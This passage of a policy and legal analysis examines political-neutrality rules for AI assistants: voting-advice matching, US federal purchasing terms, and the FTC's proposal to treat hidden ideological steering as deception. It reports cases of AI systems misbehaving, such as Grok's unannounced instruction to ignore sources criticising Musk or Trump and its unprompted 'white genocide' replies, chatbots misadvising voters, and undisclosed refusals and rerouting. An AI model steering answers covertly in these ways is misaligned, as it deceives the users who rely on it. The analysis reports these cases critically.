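The advice splits evenly between left and right, as the users do. Yet 24 people were given the wrong party's name, and each small party lost four-fifths of the recommendations it should have had. Comparing the two columns reveals this problem, but it would miss others. If the assistant had swapped the advice for ten supporters of the large left-wing party with the advice for ten supporters of the large right-wing one, every total would be correct, but 20 people would have been badly advised. An inspector therefore has to check each user's advice against that user's views.

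A duty to refuse would prevent both failures. It is also the easiest duty to check, and it makes some sense in a country where the assistant can send people to a good questionnaire instead. In an American school-board election, there may be no such questionnaire. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum for a 2026 school-board election and asked an AI which candidates most closely matched his views. A strict duty to refuse would have denied him that help. It would also encourage users to get around it by asking which party would cut their taxes, then which would build more homes, until the answer was obvious.

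Giving every party equal space, much like the American equal-time rule for candidates, is workable with two parties but impractical with many. The Dutch ballot of 2025 had 27, so a hundred words on each would make an answer of 2,700 words. Most people would stop reading after the first few parties, so the sequence would matter more than equal length. The Cologne court's order supports a more modest requirement that users can easily reach every party's result, whether or not each party gets a paragraph.

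An assistant could instead give each party space according to its support. German law already permits something like this when public bodies provide services to parties. Section 5 of the Political Parties Act lets them provide more to more important parties, judged partly by past elections, as long as every party gets the minimum needed to serve the purpose. This is a sensible way to write a short answer to a general question such as "Who is standing?", but a poor basis for a recommendation, because a party's popularity does not tell a particular voter whether she agrees with it. It would also keep new parties obscure by giving them little space. Someone would have to choose between polls and the last result as the measure of support, and the 2025 Dutch election showed how quickly either can go out of date.

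Matching parties to the user's stated views is the only one of the four that answers the question. Neutrality here means users with the same views get the same advice, and every party can come first. An inspector can check this as the AP did, by testing the assistant with profiles whose best match is known in advance.

The method still involves political choices. A questionnaire with ten statements about immigration and one about housing will match people mainly on immigration. Anyone can read the Wahl-O-Mat's statements and redo the arithmetic, whereas van der Burgt complained that neither the AP nor the public could work out why a chatbot gave a particular answer. An assistant may also match users to parties by guessing who they are. If a user says only that she is left-wing, the assistant should ask her more questions, because the chatbots in the Dutch test went wrong by naming the biggest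 left-wing party.

A legislature that wanted an assistant to match voters with parties could therefore require it to leave the scoring to a published formula, applied to positions the parties supplied, and to show the results for every party. The language model would explain the statements, which a questionnaire does badly. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that Wahl-O-Mat users who don't understand a statement click at random, and that a chatbot can explain the terms. People without a degree were the most likely to enjoy his team's chatbot and feel better informed. The German service wahl.chat already takes its answers from party manifestos and tells users when a party has no stated position. Its co-founder, Michel Schimpf, admits that a determined user can still push it towards a biased answer.

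Such a law would conflict with Anthropic's later instructions for Claude, which let it name a fitting candidate but never a party. That distinction works in a school-board race, but in a Dutch general election every candidate stands on a party's list, so Claude could not name a candidate without also pointing to the party.

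## US federal purchasing rules: "ideological neutrality" as a contract term

Since December 2025, US federal agencies that buy a large language model have had to include terms about truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the contract. These terms bind only companies that sell to the government.

### The executive order

The terms originate in Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI". Its description of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex and using concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

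The order cites three incidents without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. A third generated a response telling a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so would prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

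No single rule would have covered all of these. The pictures were inaccurate, so a duty of accuracy would have covered them. The refusal was unequal treatment, which an inspector could detect by sending both requests. The advice about misgendering was a moral judgment, so no factual check can show that it is false, although nearly everyone would find it absurd.

The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order gives DEI as its example of such a dogma. This principle also forbids developers to "intentionally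 encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

### Intent, judgments and the exception

Only the ban on encoding judgments expressly refers to the developer's intent. The requirement that the model be a neutral tool does not, although the word "manipulate" suggests a deliberate act. A developer may break the ban by telling its raters to prefer pro-tenant answers, but does not break it if its model picked up a stronger pro-tenant lean from web text.

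The order does not define a "partisan or ideological" judgment. An instruction to praise one party would clearly count. Most people would also call "tenants' security matters more than landlords' income" an ideological judgment. "Rent caps reduce the supply of flats" is harder to classify, because it is an empirical claim that one side makes more often. If a developer trains its model to treat that claim as established, whether that decision is ideological depends partly on whether the claim is true.

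The exception covers ideological judgments that are "prompted", meaning the user asks for them, as in the request for an op-ed on abortion law, or "readily accessible", meaning the user can easily find out about them. The order directs the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and describes the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". Read this way, the order imposes something closer to a disclosure duty than a ban. A company could publish an instruction to favour tenants and argue that it had complied, although an agency might reply that the tool was still not neutral.

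### What vendors have to show

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum, M-26-04, was issued by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It repeats both principles but omits the reference to DEI. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

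Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources that help people use the product, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three for all their customers, which makes compliance easy. But an agency may learn little about political slant from these documents, since a model card does not have to include a political test.

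An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the assistant, can ask for "enhanced" information. This includes system prompts, content filters, relevant work done during training, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. The agency can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. The memorandum gives the example of paired prompts on political topics, such as one request for the case for rent control and another for the case against it. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

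Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to set up procedures for their staff to report violations. These procedures resemble the complaints system under the fairness doctrine, but the FCC required a listener to show that a station's overall programming had neglected one side. The memorandum does not specify how many slanted answers amount to a violation. Because a system may answer the same question differently each time, one complaint proves little, but a hundred similar complaints would justify a proper test.

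Vought tells agencies to label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. A slanted answer alone is not supposed to end a contract. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment. A vendor that promised neutrality in good faith and failed to achieve it would be in a much better position than one that hid a slanted system prompt.

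The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it. The order has no expiry date, so if the memorandum lapsed, agencies would still have to follow the principles, but with less guidance. A draft Senate bill would write the duty into statute.

### From the March draft to the final clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, tried to turn the principles into a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, was stricter than the order in several ways. It kept the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments but dropped the exception for judgments that users had asked for or could easily discover, so publishing a slanted system prompt would no longer have been a defence.

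The March draft also barred an AI system from refusing government work because of its provider's "discretionary policies". If an agency had asked for an op-ed in favour of a stricter abortion law, the company could not have refused by citing a policy against writing political advocacy. The draft came out during a dispute over a similar demand. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Defense Department had insisted on using Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and after the dispute the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

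GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that the revision removed the bar on refusals and the mention of DEI but made the neutrality duty stricter. Contractors now had to ensure compliance, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes a new list of ways a contractor might introduce a slant, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), retrieval and system prompts. The sentence banning partisan judgments still had no exception for those the user requested.

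The June draft gave contractors more protection if an agency accused them of bias. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that they would receive written notice and a chance to fix the problem before they became liable for decommissioning costs, the expense of taking the system out of service. The government could still test models with its own undisclosed benchmarks, but it would have to explain the basis for an adverse finding. This was a sensible compromise because companies couldn't train their models to pass questions they hadn't seen, but would still learn enough about a failure to correct it.

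Most of the objections concerned control, because many federal contractors build products on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that such a contractor could configure everything correctly and still be liable for the underlying model's behaviour. The Coalition asked GSA to replace "neutral, nonpartisan" with testable criteria, and to hold contractors liable only for problems connected to their own conduct. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies software platforms that run other companies' models, called the approach "irrational" and wanted the whole rule withdrawn. BSA, a software trade association, argued that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. The Electronic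 Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined three other advocacy groups in urging GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

GSA largely gave in, dropping the ban on partisan judgments and most references to the principles from the final clause (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without naming DEI | Requirement removed |
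| Effort expected | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with both principles | Ensure compliance with both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to give factual, objective answers |
| Government tests for bias | Benchmarks could stay secret | Basis disclosed after an adverse finding | Tests may cover "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Percentage cap set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |

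The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a change GSA can make to its contract rules before formal rulemaking, which is still to come. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to include the clause in a November update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts open to many agencies. Neither Wiley nor Will reports that an agency has suspended or ended a contract over biased answers, so nobody yet knows how much slant the government would tolerate.

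The executive order's neutrality principle still binds agencies. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who thinks GSA's changes show how unworkable the requirement was, though the executive order limits how far GSA can go. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists the principles. An agency could add its own neutrality terms to an order it places, and the executive order appears to require this.

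One change gives the government more power to suspend a model. The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the contractor fixed its performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend it "at any time", according to Will. An official who disliked an assistant's politics might therefore be able to suspend it without arguing that it had broken any principle.

### Rent control on a government website

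Suppose the federal housing department puts an assistant on its public website, and a visitor asks, "Should my city adopt rent control?" Under the truth-seeking principle, the assistant should explain that rent caps help current tenants but lead some landlords to take apartments off the rental market, and say how confident researchers are about each effect. The principle does not determine which effect matters more. An answer that left that judgment to the city would probably satisfy both the truth-seeking and ideological neutrality principles.

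The harder cases depend on where a slant comes from. If the answer gives most of its space to tenants because the training text did, the developer has not intentionally encoded that slant, though the department could still complain that the tool is not neutral. If the developer wrote "mention effects on housing supply whenever rents come up" in the system prompt, the instruction was deliberate, but the developer could defend it as an aid to accuracy. If the developer had published the prompt, it could also point out under the order that visitors were able to read it.

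If the visitor says she is campaigning for rent control and wants help with a speech, the order's exception plainly allows a one-sided speech. GSA's spring and summer drafts did not, although a contractor could have argued that the judgments in the speech were the visitor's own. The final clause handles this case better because a speech she requested is not "unsolicited" ideological content.

The department could also introduce the slant itself by buying an even-handed model and adding an instruction to argue against rent control. The order regulates which models agencies buy and what developers put into them, but it does not clearly forbid an agency from adding such an instruction. The memorandum lists customisable system instructions among the features an agency may ask vendors about. This gap is serious because the case for neutrality is strongest when the government itself is speaking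 to citizens, yet the duty falls on its supplier.

### When truth and neutrality conflict

An accurate picture of the Founding Fathers satisfies both principles, since it also does not promote an ideology. The principles can conflict when an accurate answer helps one side of a political dispute.

Most of these conflicts can be resolved by putting accuracy first and applying neutrality only to what the evidence leaves open, much as under the British code. For example, human-caused warming is a well-supported finding, not an "ideological dogma", so neutrality would not require an assistant to treat it as an open question. But the order does not establish this priority, and an official who thought the finding was partisan could read the order differently.

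The order also makes the conflict worse by treating certain concepts as ideological in themselves. Suppose a government analyst asks whether unconscious bias affects hiring. A truthful answer would describe experiments in which employers received matching CVs under different names, and explain that researchers disagree about how much unconscious attitudes affect behaviour. The assistant can't give that answer without using a concept that the order lists as part of DEI. The order's phrase "incorporation of concepts" doesn't distinguish between explaining a concept and promoting it, though a sensible official would.

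On rent control, the conflict would be about emphasis. If the research on housing supply were much stronger than the research on tenants' long-term welfare, a truthful answer would express more confidence about supply, and landlords would like it better than tenants would. Giving both findings equal confidence would look more neutral but mislead the city.

GSA's final clause avoids much of this problem by keeping the duty to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and dropping the duty to be nonpartisan, but the government's right to test for ideological content brings some of it back. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that that phrase could mean very different things to different people and might become code for content that officials dislike.

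### Whether training records can prove intent

A system prompt is the best evidence of intent, because someone wrote it for a purpose and the memorandum lets agencies ask for it. Instructions to raters would be nearly as useful. If a guideline required raters to mark down any answer that mentioned housing supply, an inspector would need little other evidence of intent.

Most records would be more ambiguous. Developers deliberately filter training text for quality, remove duplicates and buy collections of documents, and these decisions can shift a model's politics even if nobody intends it. A log would show that a developer removed a certain website, but might not show whether the reason was the site's opinions or the quality of its writing.

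The pictures of historical figures are an example. They evidently came from Google's Gemini, which stopped generating images of people in February 2024 after users shared similar results. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The records would therefore have shown that Google intended to produce diverse images, but not that it intended to misrepresent the Founding Fathers. Whether Google "intentionally encoded" an ideological judgment depends on which of those intentions the phrase refers to.

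It is also unclear whether knowing about a bias counts as intending it. Suppose a developer did nothing to make its model favour tenants, but its own tests show that the model does, and it sells the model anyway. The order's wording suggests that this is not a breach, since leaving a bias in place is different from encoding one. That reading would let a developer ignore a large bias as long as nobody had planned it, but treating knowledge as intent would discourage developers from running the tests that the memorandum asks about.

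Intent is even harder to establish when the contractor did not make the model. GSA's June wording prohibited the contractor from intentionally introducing judgments. A reseller that knew nothing about how the model was trained could not easily break that rule, but it would still have had to ensure that the model was neutral, regardless of intent. The Coalition's proposal to limit liability to a contractor's own conduct would have removed this contradiction. It would also have left nobody responsible to the agency for a slanted base model unless the developer accepted the same duty in its own contract.

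An agency that wants to reduce slant would do better to test the AI's answers and require corrections, and to allege intent only when documents clearly show it. The order's remedy fits this approach because vendors get a reasonable period to fix problems before the agency can charge them decommissioning costs.

### The government as a customer

The order's justification is that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice truthfulness to an ideology. This distinction between regulating and buying has considerable merit. An agency may choose a word processor without violating the rights of the companies that lose the sale, and it has good reasons to want reliable analysis. The government is also choosing its own words when it answers the public through an assistant.

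Supreme Court cases about federal grants support part of this argument. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld a ban on abortion counselling in family-planning projects that received federal money, noting that the organisations could still provide it outside those projects. But in 2013 it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but not use it to control what the groups said elsewhere.

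This distinction is awkward for AI because a developer usually trains one base model and sells it to everyone. A condition about the system prompt on a government website affects only that website, but a condition about training data or fine-tuning may change the answers that ordinary customers receive, because training a separate model for the government is expensive. The parts most open to a constitutional challenge are the order's instruction that agencies buy only models "developed in accordance with" its principles and the express mention of training data in GSA's June draft.

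Critics could also cite the order's opening lines, which discuss how "Americans of all ages" learn and get information, as evidence that it was meant to change what the public hears from AI. If that was its purpose, the order resembles the Texas law in *Moody*, where the Supreme Court rejected the state's aim of correcting the mix of opinions. The government could answer that companies are free not to sell to it, and that those that do may configure their systems separately for government users. GSA's March draft, for instance, would have tested systems as configured for those users. This answer is strong if companies can comply by changing the system prompt, but weak if they would have to retrain the model.

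Contractors also have some protection against political punishment. In 1996 the Court held that a county could not end a rubbish haulier's contract in retaliation for his criticism of its officials. The same principle should prevent an agency from dropping an AI company because its chief executive opposed the president. But retaliation would be difficult to prove if the contract let the agency cite "ideological content" or suspend the model without giving a reason. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but still gives an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

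## The US Federal Trade Commission's proposal to treat hidden ideological steering as deception

The federal purchasing rules bind only companies that sell AI to the government. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy for companies that sell it to other customers. Under this policy, a company would probably be deceiving its customers if it secretly steered its model's answers towards an ideological goal, but not if it did so openly.

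### Where the proposal came from

The FTC was carrying out Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 mainly to restrain state regulation of AI. Congress had already declined to do this in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as Moriarty recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models.

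The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July, almost four months after that deadline. The vote was 2–0, and the Commission had no members from the opposing party at the time. It took public comments until the end of the month. In late August the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since then or brought a case under the statement.

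Even a final policy statement would not have the force of law. Such statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue, as the law firm BCLP explains in *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, and a court would decide for itself what the FTC Act prohibits. But companies might change their products to avoid an investigation.

### The argument in five steps

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a test from 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC applies this test to AI.

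1. Companies promise to aim for the best answer. The FTC infers this from marketing, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and from the basic appeal of a product that people use to solve their own problems. It concludes that companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
2. Users rely on the promise. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90 per cent of users do not check AI answers any further. It comes from a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.
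3. Steering can break the promise. The FTC's examples include training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts, or to avoid politically sensitive topics without telling users.
4. The difference is material, because customers may pay for a product that does not work as advertised and act on answers that the company has deliberately made worse.
5. Undisclosed steering is therefore probably deceptive, whatever the company's motive. It makes no difference whether the company wanted profit, gave in to public pressure, shared its employees' politics or was obeying a state law.

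Suppose a developer favours rent control and secretly trains its assistant to play down research showing that caps reduce the supply of flats. A user who asks whether her city should adopt rent control expects help making up her mind, but the developer has used her question to promote its own view. Under the FTC's theory, this is deception, though it would not be if the model had picked up the same habit from web text.

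The FTC exempts errors caused by the technology's limits, usually called hallucinations, although a company may not understate how often they happen. It also exempts cybersecurity measures and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect. According to *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that systems balance accuracy against other aims, such as brevity, and that users sometimes ask for inaccurate output, as in fiction. A user who requests a one-sided op-ed on abortion has chosen the objective, so the assistant deceives nobody by writing it.

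A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its other objective. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure has to dispel the idea that the company designed the system to give the most accurate answer. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. The more the objective would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

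The proposal therefore does not require neutrality. An assistant could argue for tenants and still comply by announcing this on every screen. A developer might violate the proposal by quietly training an assistant to give both sides equal space, because balance is also an objective that the user did not request. The FTC would probably reply that users expect balance, but it would need evidence of that, and some users plainly want a straight answer.

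### Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a state law that could cause deception is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado has replaced the act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC argues that the new version could still make developers liable when customers use their products to discriminate, so developers might alter their models' answers to protect themselves. It reasons that a state law requiring deception conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts (overrides) it.

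This argument is weak because disclosure would remove the deception, and Colorado does not require secrecy. A company can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado, tell users it has done so, and comply with both laws. Moriarty, who advised an earlier FTC chair, makes this point. So does Sayyed (2026) in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, a TechFreedom publication that is more sympathetic to the FTC's concerns.

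The FTC could still argue that such laws are preempted because they obstruct the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests a basis for this argument, which is that state pressure may lead developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. But courts have narrowed this kind of preemption. Moriarty notes that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

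Some critics of the FTC's plan share the agency's dislike of state regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that laws like Colorado's interfere with developers' speech. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points out that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. Software that scores job applicants is much easier to regulate than an assistant that discusses rent control.

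### The case for the proposal

Apart from its claim about state law, the proposal contains a reasonable consumer-protection rule. Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers pursued objectives materially different from what they would expect. Similarly, a financial adviser's client would want to know that the adviser earned a commission on the funds he recommended, even if the funds were good.

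Hidden steering is also hard for customers to discover. Anyone can compare two newspapers' reports on the same bill, but a user normally sees only her own conversation with an assistant and does not know what it left out. The persuasion experiments described earlier also suggest that hidden steering is the better-established danger.

The FTC has already acted against companies over claims about their AI products, including DoNotPay, which claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Moriarty reads the new proposal as an extension of such cases. He thinks the FTC could punish false claims about a model but not the opinions in its answers, so a company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked if it did not suggest otherwise. He adds that the same reasoning would apply to an assistant that appeared to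 recommend the best product for the user but secretly favoured advertisers.

The FTC provides little evidence that companies practice ideological steering. BCLP notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. According to Sayyed, the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts comes from a Fox News report about one Anthropic employee's remarks. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its investigative powers to find out what companies promise and what users expect.

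### Whether there is an unsteered model to compare with

Critics object that "steering" implies a model that would be accurate without the developer's interference. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by another law firm, argues that no such model exists. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, make the same argument in a joint comment. A model that has only learned to predict text may repeat common falsehoods. Developers have to steer it toward accuracy by deciding which answers to reward and when it should guess or answer "I don't know".

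Efforts to reduce bias do not always make a model less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial-recognition systems, which developers trained mostly on white men's faces and which worked badly for other people. Better training data made the systems both less biased and more accurate.

The best reply is that a deception case compares what the company claimed with what it did, so it needs no unsteered model. A carmaker designs every part of a car, and its fuel-economy figures can still be proved false. If a developer says it never instructs its assistant to favour a party, but its system prompt contains such an instruction, the claim is false regardless of what the model would have said without the instruction.

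This reply works well for a specific claim but less well for the general promise that the FTC finds in slogans. Sayyed explains that the FTC's rules require outside evidence, such as a survey, when an implied claim is not reasonably clear from an advertisement. "Like an expert in your pocket" is closer to the kind of boast that, under the law, customers are expected to discount. The figure on fact-checking shows that people accept the answers, not what they believe about how the company trained the model.

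The FTC could argue instead that a company deceives customers by keeping quiet about its objectives, but the agency has rejected a similar argument before. In *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, it declined to treat mere silence about the danger as deception, saying that this would expand the concept "virtually without limits".

### Who decides what the best answer would have been

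ZwillGen asked three assistants to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong, so it would be odd to accuse one company of supplying a worse product. The rent-control question has the same difficulty, because the best answer depends partly on how much weight the city gives to tenants, landlords and future residents.

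Sayyed would solve this by limiting the policy to verifiable claims about matters such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. This would make the policy much easier to apply but would leave out most of the political slant that prompted it. A company could train its assistant to put tenants first in every answer about rents without making any false claim of this kind.

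Another reply relies on intent. On ZwillGen's reading, the FTC would look for a company that deliberately made its answers worse to serve some other aim. If the developer's records showed that it thought an answer was worse, an official would not need a personal view about the best answer. An email reading "the supply research is solid, but train the model to leave it out" would be enough to show this.

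Such emails are probably rare. Oddly, this version of the test also catches a cynical developer but not a sincere one who gives tenants' interests more space because he believes that makes a better answer. The Cato Institute also asks how the FTC would tell deliberate manipulation from a mistake. Records could settle some cases, but the FTC concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

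### Whether an accuracy rule takes sides

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a government accuracy standard would be unconstitutional even if officials applied it fairly. They compare it to an agency declaring that newspapers promise to report the truth, then ordering any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The Cato Institute asks whether the FTC could have sued Fox News over its old slogan, "Fair & Balanced".

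Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. This is a good answer if the FTC pursues specific claims. For example, a newspaper that sold reviews after telling readers it never accepted payment for them could face a fraud case without any threat to press freedom. But to decide whether "Fair & Balanced" was true, a court would have to judge the network's entire coverage, and "truth-seeking" has the same problem.

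The FTC's choice of examples weakens its reply. Sayyed points out that the agency's examples of deceptive steering concern "equity", historical injustices and "left-wing ideology", while it exempts some safety refusals without explaining why users would expect them. The Cato Institute says Anthropic's Fable 5 sends certain potentially dangerous requests to a less capable model. Some users therefore get something other than what they asked for, as they would with an undisclosed equity objective. The FTC offers no evidence that users expect this rerouting but not an equity objective, though that may well be true.

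Sayyed's solution is to apply the rule to any undisclosed objective, whatever its politics, when there is evidence that users expected something else and that the difference mattered. That would remove the bias from the rule's text, but officials could still choose whom to investigate. A later Commission could use the same power against models whose answers on vaccines or climate it disliked. If a court thought the real aim was to "un-bias" private expression, the Supreme Court's refusal in *Moody* to let a state do so would be a serious obstacle.

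### Whether the disclosure would be compelled speech

The government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. It has much less power to make them express an opinion. A company that trains its assistant to avoid discriminatory answers may believe the training makes the assistant more accurate. A rule requiring the company to tell customers that it puts equity before accuracy would force it to admit to something it denies.

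The FTC could reply that a company may choose its own words or stop making the misleading claim. Sayyed recommends an explicit assurance that a factual description of the system's objectives will suffice. But if, as the FTC argues, the claim comes partly from the nature of the product, a company may be unable to stop making it, and could need a disclaimer even after removing every slogan from its website.

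Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF prefer a duty to publish system prompts. A system prompt already exists, so the company would not have to write a statement about its own ideology, and readers could judge the instructions for themselves. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants supported some degree of transparency about system prompts. But the prompt would not show what instructions raters received or how the company chose its training data.

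### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about an informal test in which chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Some ranked Trump last, and one declined to rank the presidents. Bailey suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers under Missouri law and demanded internal records about how they designed their systems.

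The FTC's theory would not support a case on those facts. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a judgment, so ranking Trump low cannot prove that the answer is inaccurate. Even if it could, the answer might reflect what journalists and historians have written about him rather than a deliberate choice by the company. Bailey would have needed evidence, such as an instruction or a guideline for raters, that a company had set out to lower Trump's ranking. He would also have needed to show that this contradicted a claim the company had made to consumers.

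Hidden steering is more harmful when the assistant appears to have answered the question in full than when it refuses. A user who is refused such a ranking knows that she has not received one and can ask another chatbot. A company that had secretly trained its chatbot to refuse might still seem to be in more trouble, since the FTC lists the avoidance of sensitive topics among its examples.

The case also shows why a rule based on intent does little to prevent political pressure. The company holds the evidence of its intent, so an official has a plausible reason to demand that evidence before knowing whether anything is wrong. Complying costs the company money, and it could avoid the next demand at little expense by moving the president up the rankings. Genevieve Lakier's objection to Bailey's threat would apply equally to the FTC.

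### Grok's changing instructions

xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 fit the theory much better. In February users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI had not announced the instruction. An executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

A user who asked Grok at that time which public figures spread the most misinformation would have wanted to know what the evidence showed, but the instruction removed evidence about two people, one of whom owned the company. To make the FTC's case, an inspector could run the same model with and without the instruction, so the agency would not need an unsteered model or a perfect answer for comparison. xAI also advertised Grok as "truth-seeking". That claim may be too vague to enforce on its own, but it is hard to reconcile with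 an instruction to ignore sources because of whom they criticise.

xAI's best defence would be that the company never approved the instruction. The FTC holds that a motive is no excuse for deception, but its theory still depends on the company having steered the answers on purpose. A court might accept that one employee's unapproved change does not count if the company reversed it promptly. The defence would be less persuasive if such changes kept happening. In May Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It then started to publish Grok's system prompts online.

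The July instruction to assume media bias was therefore public, although xAI did not draw users' attention to it. Reporters found the line in the published file within days, but a person using Grok on X would have had no reason to look there. Publication might count as making the instruction "readily accessible" under the federal purchasing order, but the FTC would probably want a notice in the app. xAI could also argue that distrust of the media made Grok more accurate. The FTC would then have to decide whether that was true, or at least whether xAI sincerely believed it.

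Two of these three changes favoured Musk, Trump or the political right's criticism of the press, and the third brought up a cause that Musk had promoted. They are better evidence of steering than anything the FTC offers about "equity", and the FTC could have started with them if it wanted to show that its rule was neutral.

### What an honest disclosure would say

An ordinary assistant, with no secret political agenda, would still need a disclosure if the FTC's theory were correct, because its developer has trained it to pursue several objectives at once. An honest version might read:

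> We train this assistant to be accurate, but also to avoid taking sides on disputed political questions, to refuse some requests, and to avoid answers that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These other aims can affect what it includes and leaves out. It may also have political leanings that we did not intend.

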